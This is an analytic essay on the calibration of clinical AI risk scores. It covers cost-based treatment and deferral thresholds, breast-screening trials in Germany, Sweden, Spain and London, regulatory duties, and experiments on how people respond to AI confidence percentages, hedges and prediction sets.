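Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of illness for each patient in a group where 15% are ill. A doctor who trusts the model expects a loss of 0.45 per patient without treatment and 0.95 with it, so treats none of them. The actual expected loss is 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 per patient, whereas treating them all would have reduced it to 0.85.

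This model might divide every true risk by three, which leaves the order of the patients and the AUROC unchanged. This error does no harm to patients far from the treatment threshold. The model predicts 2% for people with a true risk of 6% and 20% for people with a true risk of 60%, so the doctor still makes the right choice for both groups. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* also notes that miscalibration matters most for risks close to the threshold.

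Some decisions need only a ranking. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that uncalibrated scores can still be used for "top-K" decisions, such as giving 50 available appointments to the 50 highest-scoring patients. A San Francisco hospital for low-income patients has a programme that works in roughly this way. Women whose mammograms scored in the top 10% for cancer risk could have them read the same day, according to HealthDay's *AI risk stratification can ID high risk women from screening mammograms* (2026). But the hospital can't tell from a ranking alone whether 10% is the right share, or whether the women just below the cut-off also need urgent attention.

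### When a model is worse than no model

Two classifiers in the first section, Sharp and Inflated, ranked 100 scans identically. Sharp gave an 80% probability of disease to 20 scans, of which 16 showed disease, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 did. Inflated gave the same two groups 99% and 40%. Suppose a missed case does seven units of harm and a false alarm does three, so the threshold for flagging a scan is 30%.

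| Policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 20 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 0 | 80 | 240 | −0.14 |
| Follow Sharp | 4 | 4 | 40 | 0.14 |
| Follow Inflated | 0 | 80 | 240 | −0.14 |

Inflated puts every patient above the threshold, so following it costs more than ignoring it and treating nobody. The last column is a measure that medical statisticians use for such comparisons:

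net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t))/number of patients

Net benefit counts each correctly treated patient as 1 and subtracts each false alarm at a weight set by the treatment threshold. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* explains when miscalibration is likely to make a model worse than a blanket policy. Overestimating risk can make the model worse than treating nobody, especially if the threshold is above the overall rate of disease. Underestimating risk can make it worse than treating everybody if the threshold is below that rate, as happened with the patients given a 5% risk.

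Some researchers call miscalibration "clinically harmful" only if using the model does worse than both treating everyone and treating no one. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, consider this standard too lenient, because a model can beat both policies and still do much less good than it would after recalibration.

The model that divides risks by three shows why they are right. Suppose 60 of its patients have a true risk of 6%, 20 have 15% and 20 have 60%, and the treatment threshold is again 10%. Following the model has an expected cost of 67.4, which is lower than the cost of treating everybody (81.4) or nobody (167.4). Multiplying its probabilities by three would lower the cost to 57.4 without any new information about the patients.

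### Passing cases to a person

A system that can refer cases to a person needs two thresholds. In *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, for example, a program labels images above the upper threshold malignant and those below the lower one benign, and refers those in between to a person.

Costs determine these thresholds too. Suppose a missed case costs 9, a false alarm costs 1, and a doctor's review costs 0.3, including the harm from the doctor's own mistakes. If p is the probability that a patient has the condition, the expected cost is 9p for leaving the patient untreated and 1 − p for treating. Both exceed the cost of a review when p is between 3.3% and 70%, so the system should refer every patient in that range to a doctor. If a review cost more than 0.9, the system should never refer anyone, because the better of the two automatic choices never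 has an expected cost above 0.9.

Moving the thresholds further apart usually lowers the error rate among the cases the system keeps, but it sends more cases to people. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* simulated triage by a medical agent that kept a case only if its diagnosis was consistent enough across repeated runs. At a consistency threshold of 0.90, the agent kept 49.4% of cases and was right on 98.9% of them. When the threshold was instead 0.98 on the model's internal probability, it kept 22.5% and was right on 97.6%. Either way, clinicians would have had to handle more than half the cases.

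Part of the benefit of deferral comes from having people check more cases. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* describes a simulation in which a model made 222 errors in 1,000 predictions. The system deferred 235 cases, which had an error rate of 34.5%, compared with 18.4% among the rest. If people corrected 80% of the errors in the deferred cases, they would remove about 65 errors and leave about 157. At the same correction rate, deferring 235 cases at random, without any uncertainty estimate, would still remove about 42 errors and leave about 180. The 80% is an assumption, since no doctors took part in that calculation, and tired or hurried reviewers might correct far fewer errors.

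A confidence threshold also doesn't account for whether a person would do better. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its answer on each of two scans, and doctors are right 95% of the time on scans like the first but only 60% of the time on scans like the second. Only the first scan should go to a doctor. A method called learning to defer trains a system on past decisions by both the model and people to send each case to whichever is likely to do better.

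In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026), the system can also choose whether to show the doctor the AI's suggestion, which doesn't always help. The researchers believe their study is the first to test learning to defer on real medical data with human annotations, so the evidence for the method is very new.

Uncertainty thresholds, the simpler approach, may be good enough for deciding when a model should defer. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared them with learned deferral on familiar and unfamiliar medical data and found them promising. Learned deferral relies on a trained model, which can also fail on inputs unlike its training data.

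### Breast screening in use

Screening programmes offer some of the best evidence on deferral in practice. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. An AI score can indicate which scans need less attention.

The largest study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious scans to be clear, the software then showed a warning. It gave no result for the rest. Its makers had used past scans to set the thresholds so that about 60% would be tagged normal and 1.5% would trigger a warning.

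Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The software's warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. Any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed would be found only later.

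Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, so women were not assigned to the two groups at random. Some radiologists used it for scans tagged normal and switched to their old software for the others. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference depends on a statistical correction for those choices. The correction held up in several checks, but a randomised trial is stronger evidence.

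A Swedish trial, MASAI, randomised about 106,000 women. The AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported on interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screening rounds, after a scan that seemed clear. They are a better test of safety than the number of cancers found at screening, because a higher number can include cancers that would never have caused harm.

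There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that radiologists did 44% less reading without a large rise in missed cancers.

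Neither study let the software clear a scan without a human reading it. Eisemann and colleagues only estimated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, with nearly the same gain in detection.

A Spanish trial later tested this kind of automation. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the same 31,301 women were screened with standard double reading and an AI strategy in parallel. Under the AI strategy, low-risk scans were accepted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and radiologists read the rest with AI support. Reading work fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8%, which failed the trial's standard. The trial used different software and reading rules from those behind the German estimate, so it doesn't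 refute that estimate, but it is a reason not to treat such estimates as observed results.

### A threshold that stopped working

These studies support using a score to allocate radiologists' time, but none compared a calibrated score with an uncalibrated one. The German software's thresholds were based on target shares of scans, so its scores didn't need to be probabilities, but they did need to keep the same relation to risk as in the older scans.

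A British study found that this relation can change easily. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software on past scans from 115,973 women, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. It separated scans with cancer from those without equally well both times, with an AUROC of 0.98. But the threshold they had set on scans from about 2016 flagged far too many women in 2023. The software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

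The researchers raised the threshold after a few weeks, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. This is probably the clearest case in these studies of good discrimination not being enough to ensure good decisions. New equipment is one likely cause, since in the older scans the software's recall rate was 10.9% on images from a newer scanner model and 6.3% on images from its predecessor.

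Their simulation on past scans also shows why total workload can be misleading. Replacing the second reader with AI cut ordinary readings by 46.4% but raised arbitration readings, which settle disagreements between the AI and the remaining reader, by 60.3%. Total reading time still fell by about a third. But in some services radiographers can do ordinary readings and not arbitration, so the extra arbitration would fall on the scarcer staff.

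The table separates results in use from results on past scans.

| Study | Type of evidence | Cancers detected | Recalls or false alarms | Radiologists' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues | In use, not randomised | Up 17.6% | Recalls about the same | Not directly measured |
| Gommers and colleagues | In use, randomised | Up 29% (earlier report) | Same specificity | Down 44% |
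| *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* | Both strategies on every woman | Up 15.2% | Recalls up 14.8% | Down 63.6% |
| Kelly and colleagues | Simulation on past scans | Up 18% to 20% | See text | Time down 32% |

Other hospitals have planned for the extra load. ecancer's *AI helps accelerate breast cancer diagnosis for high risk women* reports that the San Francisco team analysed more than 114,000 archived mammograms before launch, partly to make sure urgent cases wouldn't overwhelm the clinic. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* tested AI as an extra check after human reading, and a team member timed the additional reviews with a stopwatch.

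Screening is an unusually favourable setting, with standardised images, one main question and records that eventually reveal most errors. General practice lacks these advantages. *AI Triage in Primary Care* finds that most AI triage systems are still at an early stage, small or limited to particular conditions. Their accuracy varies widely, and their assessments often differ from clinicians' when patients have several illnesses or are using a second language.

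### Drug discovery, elections and driving

The cost argument applies well to drug discovery. If a laboratory test costs £100 and an active compound is worth £5,000, a chemist should test every compound with more than a 2% chance of being active. Each test also shows whether the compound is active, so the company can keep checking its probabilities. In their preface to the Royal Society theme issue, Nguyen and colleagues say that AstraZeneca's use of conformal and related methods has sped up discovery and lowered costs, but they give no figures, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

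Their other main example is the *Washington Post*'s election forecasts, which inform how people interpret partial results rather than which treatment they choose. The main danger is that readers or editors treat a lead as final too soon. The newspaper can compare its forecast ranges with the results within days. However, the counties that report first may differ from those that report later, and an error shared by many counties provides little more evidence than an error in one. Therefore, even if the ranges contain the results as often as they should in one election, this is weak evidence that they will in the next.

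For automated driving, the argument is still mostly theoretical. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that a car could sound an alarm when it meets a situation it can't handle. A hospital can set a doubtful scan aside until a radiologist is free, but a car has to act immediately. Stopping may be safe in a car park and dangerous on a motorway, so the harm from abstaining depends on the situation, just as the harm from an error does. Nguyen and colleagues list autonomous systems among the busiest areas for conformal methods, but the machines they describe are agricultural weeders, not cars.

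### Average calibration and the individual patient

Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* that average accuracy can hide great uncertainty about individual people. The paper, which came out of workshops the Alan Turing Institute held with the drug company Roche, describes a patient whom a model predicts to be free of a disease, but with so much uncertainty that every outcome remains possible. That prediction is no use to the doctor, and the patient might find a confident prediction of a moderate outcome more reassuring because it would rule out the worst.

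A model that is calibrated on average can still leave a lot of avoidable harm. In the first example, treating the whole group with a 15% risk caused an average harm of 0.85 per patient. Suppose half of these patients have a risk of 2% and the other half 28%. If a model separated the two halves, the doctor could treat only the second, and the average harm would fall to 0.45. Almost half the harm under the calibrated model that gives everyone 15% therefore comes from its failure to separate them.

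This is a reason to improve discrimination while keeping calibration. A model that separated the two halves but gave both probabilities below 10% would lead the doctor to treat nobody, at a cost of 1.35. Chakraborti and colleagues accept that guarantees for individuals are limited, so in practice "personalised" has to mean averages over smaller and more relevant groups.

### Unforeseen cases

A more practical objection is that uncertainty estimates get worse as the data shift, as they did in the tests of ensembles. The usual reply is that hospitals can monitor a system and recalibrate it. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* gives the example of established heart surgery risk scores, which their developers have re-estimated or recalibrated as the predictions drifted. The London study partly supports this reply, because the researchers noticed the problem within weeks and corrected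 much of it before the software affected anyone.

But they were fortunate that the error caused too many recalls, which are obvious almost immediately. If the new scanners had lowered the scores instead, the software would have flagged fewer women, which might have looked like an improvement, and some of the missed cancers would have appeared only years later. The sites found just 73 cancers during the trial, too few to reveal a moderate fall in sensitivity. Monitoring therefore works best if hospitals investigate unexpected falls in the number of flagged cases as seriously as rises, and have people read a random sample of the scans that the system has cleared.

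### Unequal abstention

Abstention can also affect some groups much more than others, because models tend to be less certain about people who are rare in the training data. Chakraborti and colleagues cite genetic risk scores as an example, since 86% of the data in genomic studies come from people of European ancestry. If a clinic's system defers 10% of majority patients to a doctor but 50% of minority patients, the minority patients will wait longer whenever reviews cause delay. They may also get better care if the doctor's reading is more accurate than the model's, and which effect is larger depends on the clinic.

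Sometimes the system defers the wrong members of a group. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites research by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which abstention harmed patients with under-represented conditions even though overall calibration error looked small.

An example shows how this could happen. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have a rare disease. The model correctly identifies 12 of them with 60% confidence and classifies the other 8 as healthy with 95% confidence. If it abstains below 80% confidence, it refers the 12 patients it got right to a doctor and keeps its 8 wrong diagnoses. Its error rate on the rare-disease patients it still diagnoses rises from 40% to 100%. Yet these 20 patients add at most about 0.012 to the expected calibration error.

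The 8 patients would also have had the wrong answer without abstention. The policy makes matters worse if the doctor misses some of the other 12, or if staff assume the answers the system keeps are safe and stop checking them. Clinics with enough cases can look for this problem by counting errors and deferrals separately for each group and each disease.

Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disparities between groups of women, but even with more than 100,000 scans, they had too little evidence to rule out lower sensitivity for women of mixed ethnicity or women from the most deprived areas. The software also flagged Asian women and women in their fifties somewhat too often, though mainly at thresholds outside the range the researchers used.

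### What the rules require

*OmniMed-Jev* overstates what the rules require when it claims that regulators expect developers to describe calibrated uncertainty and deferral for each case. It cites the EU's AI Act and NIST among its sources.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where applicable, the information users need to interpret the output. Neither article mentions calibration or requires an uncertainty estimate for each prediction.

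A provider could therefore declare only accuracy and AUROC, which are identical for Sharp and Inflated. The duty to help users interpret the output offers some indirect protection, because a provider would have difficulty properly explaining a "40%" that really means 5%. The consistency requirement might also cover a threshold that stops working on new scanners. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, so nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will interpret these articles.

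In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, so it can't by itself make calibrated uncertainty compulsory, but the agency can ask for more evidence when it reviews a device. NIST's voluntary risk framework calls for measures of uncertainty alongside performance tests, but these mainly concern how precisely a test has measured performance. A developer could report that a model is 92% accurate, give or take two points, without providing a useful estimate of which patients the model is likely to get wrong.

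Standards for research papers are more explicit. According to *OmniMed-Jev*, recent reporting guidelines call for calibration and uncertainty, but reviews of language models in medicine show that researchers rarely report uncertainty. So a hospital that wants calibrated probabilities will probably have to ask for them in its contract and check them on its own patients.

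## How people use the uncertainty they are shown

Even when a hospital's contract requires calibrated probabilities, their effect depends on how its doctors use them. Software that refers cases automatically applies its threshold every time, but a doctor who sees "70%" beside a diagnosis can follow it, discount it or miss it. Researchers have tested how people use such numbers, though the largest experiments described below recruited members of the public online, not professionals.

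### Trust, reliance and accuracy

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

A study that measured only how often doctors agree with a system would give the same score to two doctors who followed it equally often, even if one got far more answers right. Suppose the system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and each doctor overrules it 20 times. The first overrules exactly the 20 wrong answers and gets all 100 right. The second overrules 20 at random, 16 of which were right, and gets 68, which is worse than following the system every time.

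Asking people how much they trust the system may not help either. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat in which higher agreement with the AI was associated with lower trust in it. Accuracy is what matters to patients, but measuring it requires a right answer, so these experiments can't resolve the interpretive doubts that Delacroix and colleagues don't want expressed as numbers.

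### Showing a percentage

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, made a guess, and then chose between their guess and a model's. The researchers paid them a bonus for right answers. Some participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

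The figures changed people's reliance on the model as intended. Participants who saw them chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them chose it about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide without seeing the model's prediction.

Final accuracy did not change significantly. Participants got 65% right alone, and the model got 75%. The model was more accurate at every level of confidence, even when it was unsure, and when it was confident, participants had usually already reached the same answer.

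With only nine people in each of eight groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, cite Bansal and colleagues' finding that showing numerical confidence improved people's performance at classifying sentiment and answering questions. Percentages can help, but Zhang and colleagues' result shows that choosing better when to rely on an AI doesn't necessarily lead people to make better decisions.

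People's confidence can also rise with the system's. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about 0.25 points more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points more confident when its advice was right than when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no difference.

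### Why perfect calibration can leave decisions unchanged

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 50 questions at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. A person who alone would get 80% of the first group and 55% of the second right should accept every answer, which gives 75 correct. The confidence figures are correct, but they don't change what this person should do.

The figures become useful if the person would get 76% of the second group right, perhaps because a doctor has earlier scans that the model wasn't given. The doctor should then accept the 90% answers and decide the others alone, which gives 45 + 38 = 83 right answers. The improvement depends on the person having information the model lacks, and on the figures showing when to use it.

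People can also fail to use good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they got only 49.8% right, although they would have scored close to 76% by accepting every answer if the AI performed as usual. Adding explanations didn't help. Each extra point of confidence in a participant's first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation.

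People may rely more on their experience with a system than on the confidence it reports. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that stated confidence influences what people believe about an answer, but that the accuracy they have observed has a stronger effect on whether they accept it. A doctor who has seen several errors in a week might therefore discount a 90% confidence score even if it is calibrated.

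### What readers infer from an explanation

Chatbots rarely display a confidence percentage, so users have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right after reading its explanation. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

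The models' own token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. Readers of the ordinary explanations did worse, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. All three models are old, so the gap may have changed.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging whether an answer was correct. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". A developer who trains a chatbot to write longer answers could therefore make its users more overconfident, even if the answers are no less accurate.

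Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations that opened with "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". To simulate a model that hedges accurately, they kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, readers' calibration and discrimination improved, but their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate.

The likely reason is that participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. The simulation also can't show how people would behave after weeks with a chatbot whose hedges were consistently accurate.

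### Hedges that make people check

Kim and colleagues did find that accuracy improved in an experiment where people could look things up. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the questions correctly. In two groups, half of its answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but…").

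| Group | Agreed with AI | Right overall | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy, while the smaller effects of impersonal hedges could be due to chance. First-person hedges also lowered one measure of trust, people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but barely changed another, their beliefs about how trustworthy it was.

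This is good evidence that wording matters, but not that calibrated uncertainty helps. Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was wrong. Participants in the first-person group were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers (75.7% and 73.6%). The hedges probably worked by making people more careful. In that group, 34% reported searching the internet when the answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it wasn't.

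A more accurate system would have to hedge selectively rather than at random. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, random hedges would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 70% of the time, and at 95% they would lower accuracy by about three points. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes earlier research in which hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

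The group without AI did best, and 93% of its members searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. Kim and colleagues note that this comparison is unusually unfavourable to AI because the system was wrong half the time. Even so, people who saw first-person hedges did much worse than the group without AI on the questions the system got wrong.

Choosing a phrase to express uncertainty is harder than choosing a percentage. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty" and "fairly" may be chance, but the difference between 4% and 88% is not.

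### Showing a prediction set

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 people to identify objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of name in sentences. They also randomly assigned participants to receive no help, a list of the model's top three answers, or a conformal prediction set. The lists and sets had about the same coverage, and participants knew what that coverage was.

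The table gives the improvement in accuracy from conformal sets in standard deviations, so 0.5 means half the typical spread between participants.

| Task | Average set size | Gain over no help | Gain over top-three list | Accuracy of model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

All six gains were statistically significant, which makes this some of the strongest evidence that showing people uncertainty can improve their decisions. There was no consistent effect on speed. People with conformal sets did better than the model alone on photographs, which they saw for 0.22 seconds, but worse on the other two tasks. On emotions, for example, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people with top-three lists and 67.2% for the model.

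Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. Such a set shows the model's first choice, while the top-three list showed it unranked with two others. Part of the advantage may therefore have come from seeing the likely answer rather than from seeing how uncertain the model was. A group that saw only the model's first choice would have separated the two explanations.

Cresswell and colleagues didn't test percentages, so their trial can't show whether sets or percentages are better. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is "underdefined". If a set contains diseases B and D, their probabilities might be 85% and 10%, or 48% and 47%. A doctor who sees only the set can't weigh these probabilities against the downsides of each treatment, and so needs some other rule for deciding. The set's advantage over "B, 85%" is that it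 also names D.

Doctors also shouldn't read a set as the list of diagnoses that experts would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the sets of labels that experts had given to the same images of cervical cells. The two matched exactly only about a third of the time.

### Highlighting, and how the formats compare

A program can also mark the uncertain parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on individual words, marks on the relations an answer states, and a single indication for the whole answer. Marks on words increased agreement with the AI without helping people detect errors. Marks on relations and the single indication lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. With marks on relations, people also clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, but did not agree with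 the AI more often. Some participants may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking, whereas Kim and colleagues found the opposite with first-person hedges.

| Format | Effect on judgement or reliance | Effect on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage (Zhang and colleagues) | More reliance when the model was confident | No significant change |
| Hedge matched to model's confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | Better estimates of which answers were right | No improvement |
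| Random first-person hedge (Kim and colleagues) | Less agreement | Up 8.9 points |
| Prediction set (Cresswell and colleagues) | People chose from the set about as often as its stated coverage | Better than a top-three list |
| Marks on words (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*) | More agreement | No better error detection |

The table can't be used to rank the formats, because the studies differed in their tasks, comparison groups and quality of uncertainty estimates. For instance, people in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the internet, and percentages might also have raised accuracy there.

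### Doctors and nurses

The evidence from professionals is thinner. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The paper concludes that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance, but some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores. Experts who agreed with those may have been relying on the score. The study also had no comparison group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores reduced mistakes.

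Two other clinical studies show why a warning would be useful, but neither tested one. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The developers plan to display the model's certainty in a later version. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who saw AI output changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings, but their classification in only 9.7%. Their confidence usually rose, though rereading the scan might have raised it even without AI.

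In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), nurses saw prediction intervals from a home system for detecting urinary infections and found the uncalibrated ones unclear and of little clinical value. One respondent would have been more inclined to use the tool if the range were narrower. Without a better model, however, developers can narrow a calibrated interval only by reducing its coverage.

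In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors tended to be less confident in the cases where they wrongly changed a decision on the AI's advice, and the AI's output was often unstable in those cases too. A similar overlap kept Zhang and colleagues' participants from improving. But when both the doctor and the AI are uncertain, the doctor can order a biopsy or get a second opinion, which can add information that neither has. Experiments that force people to answer immediately don't allow this, so they may underestimate how much a calibrated warning could help in a clinic.
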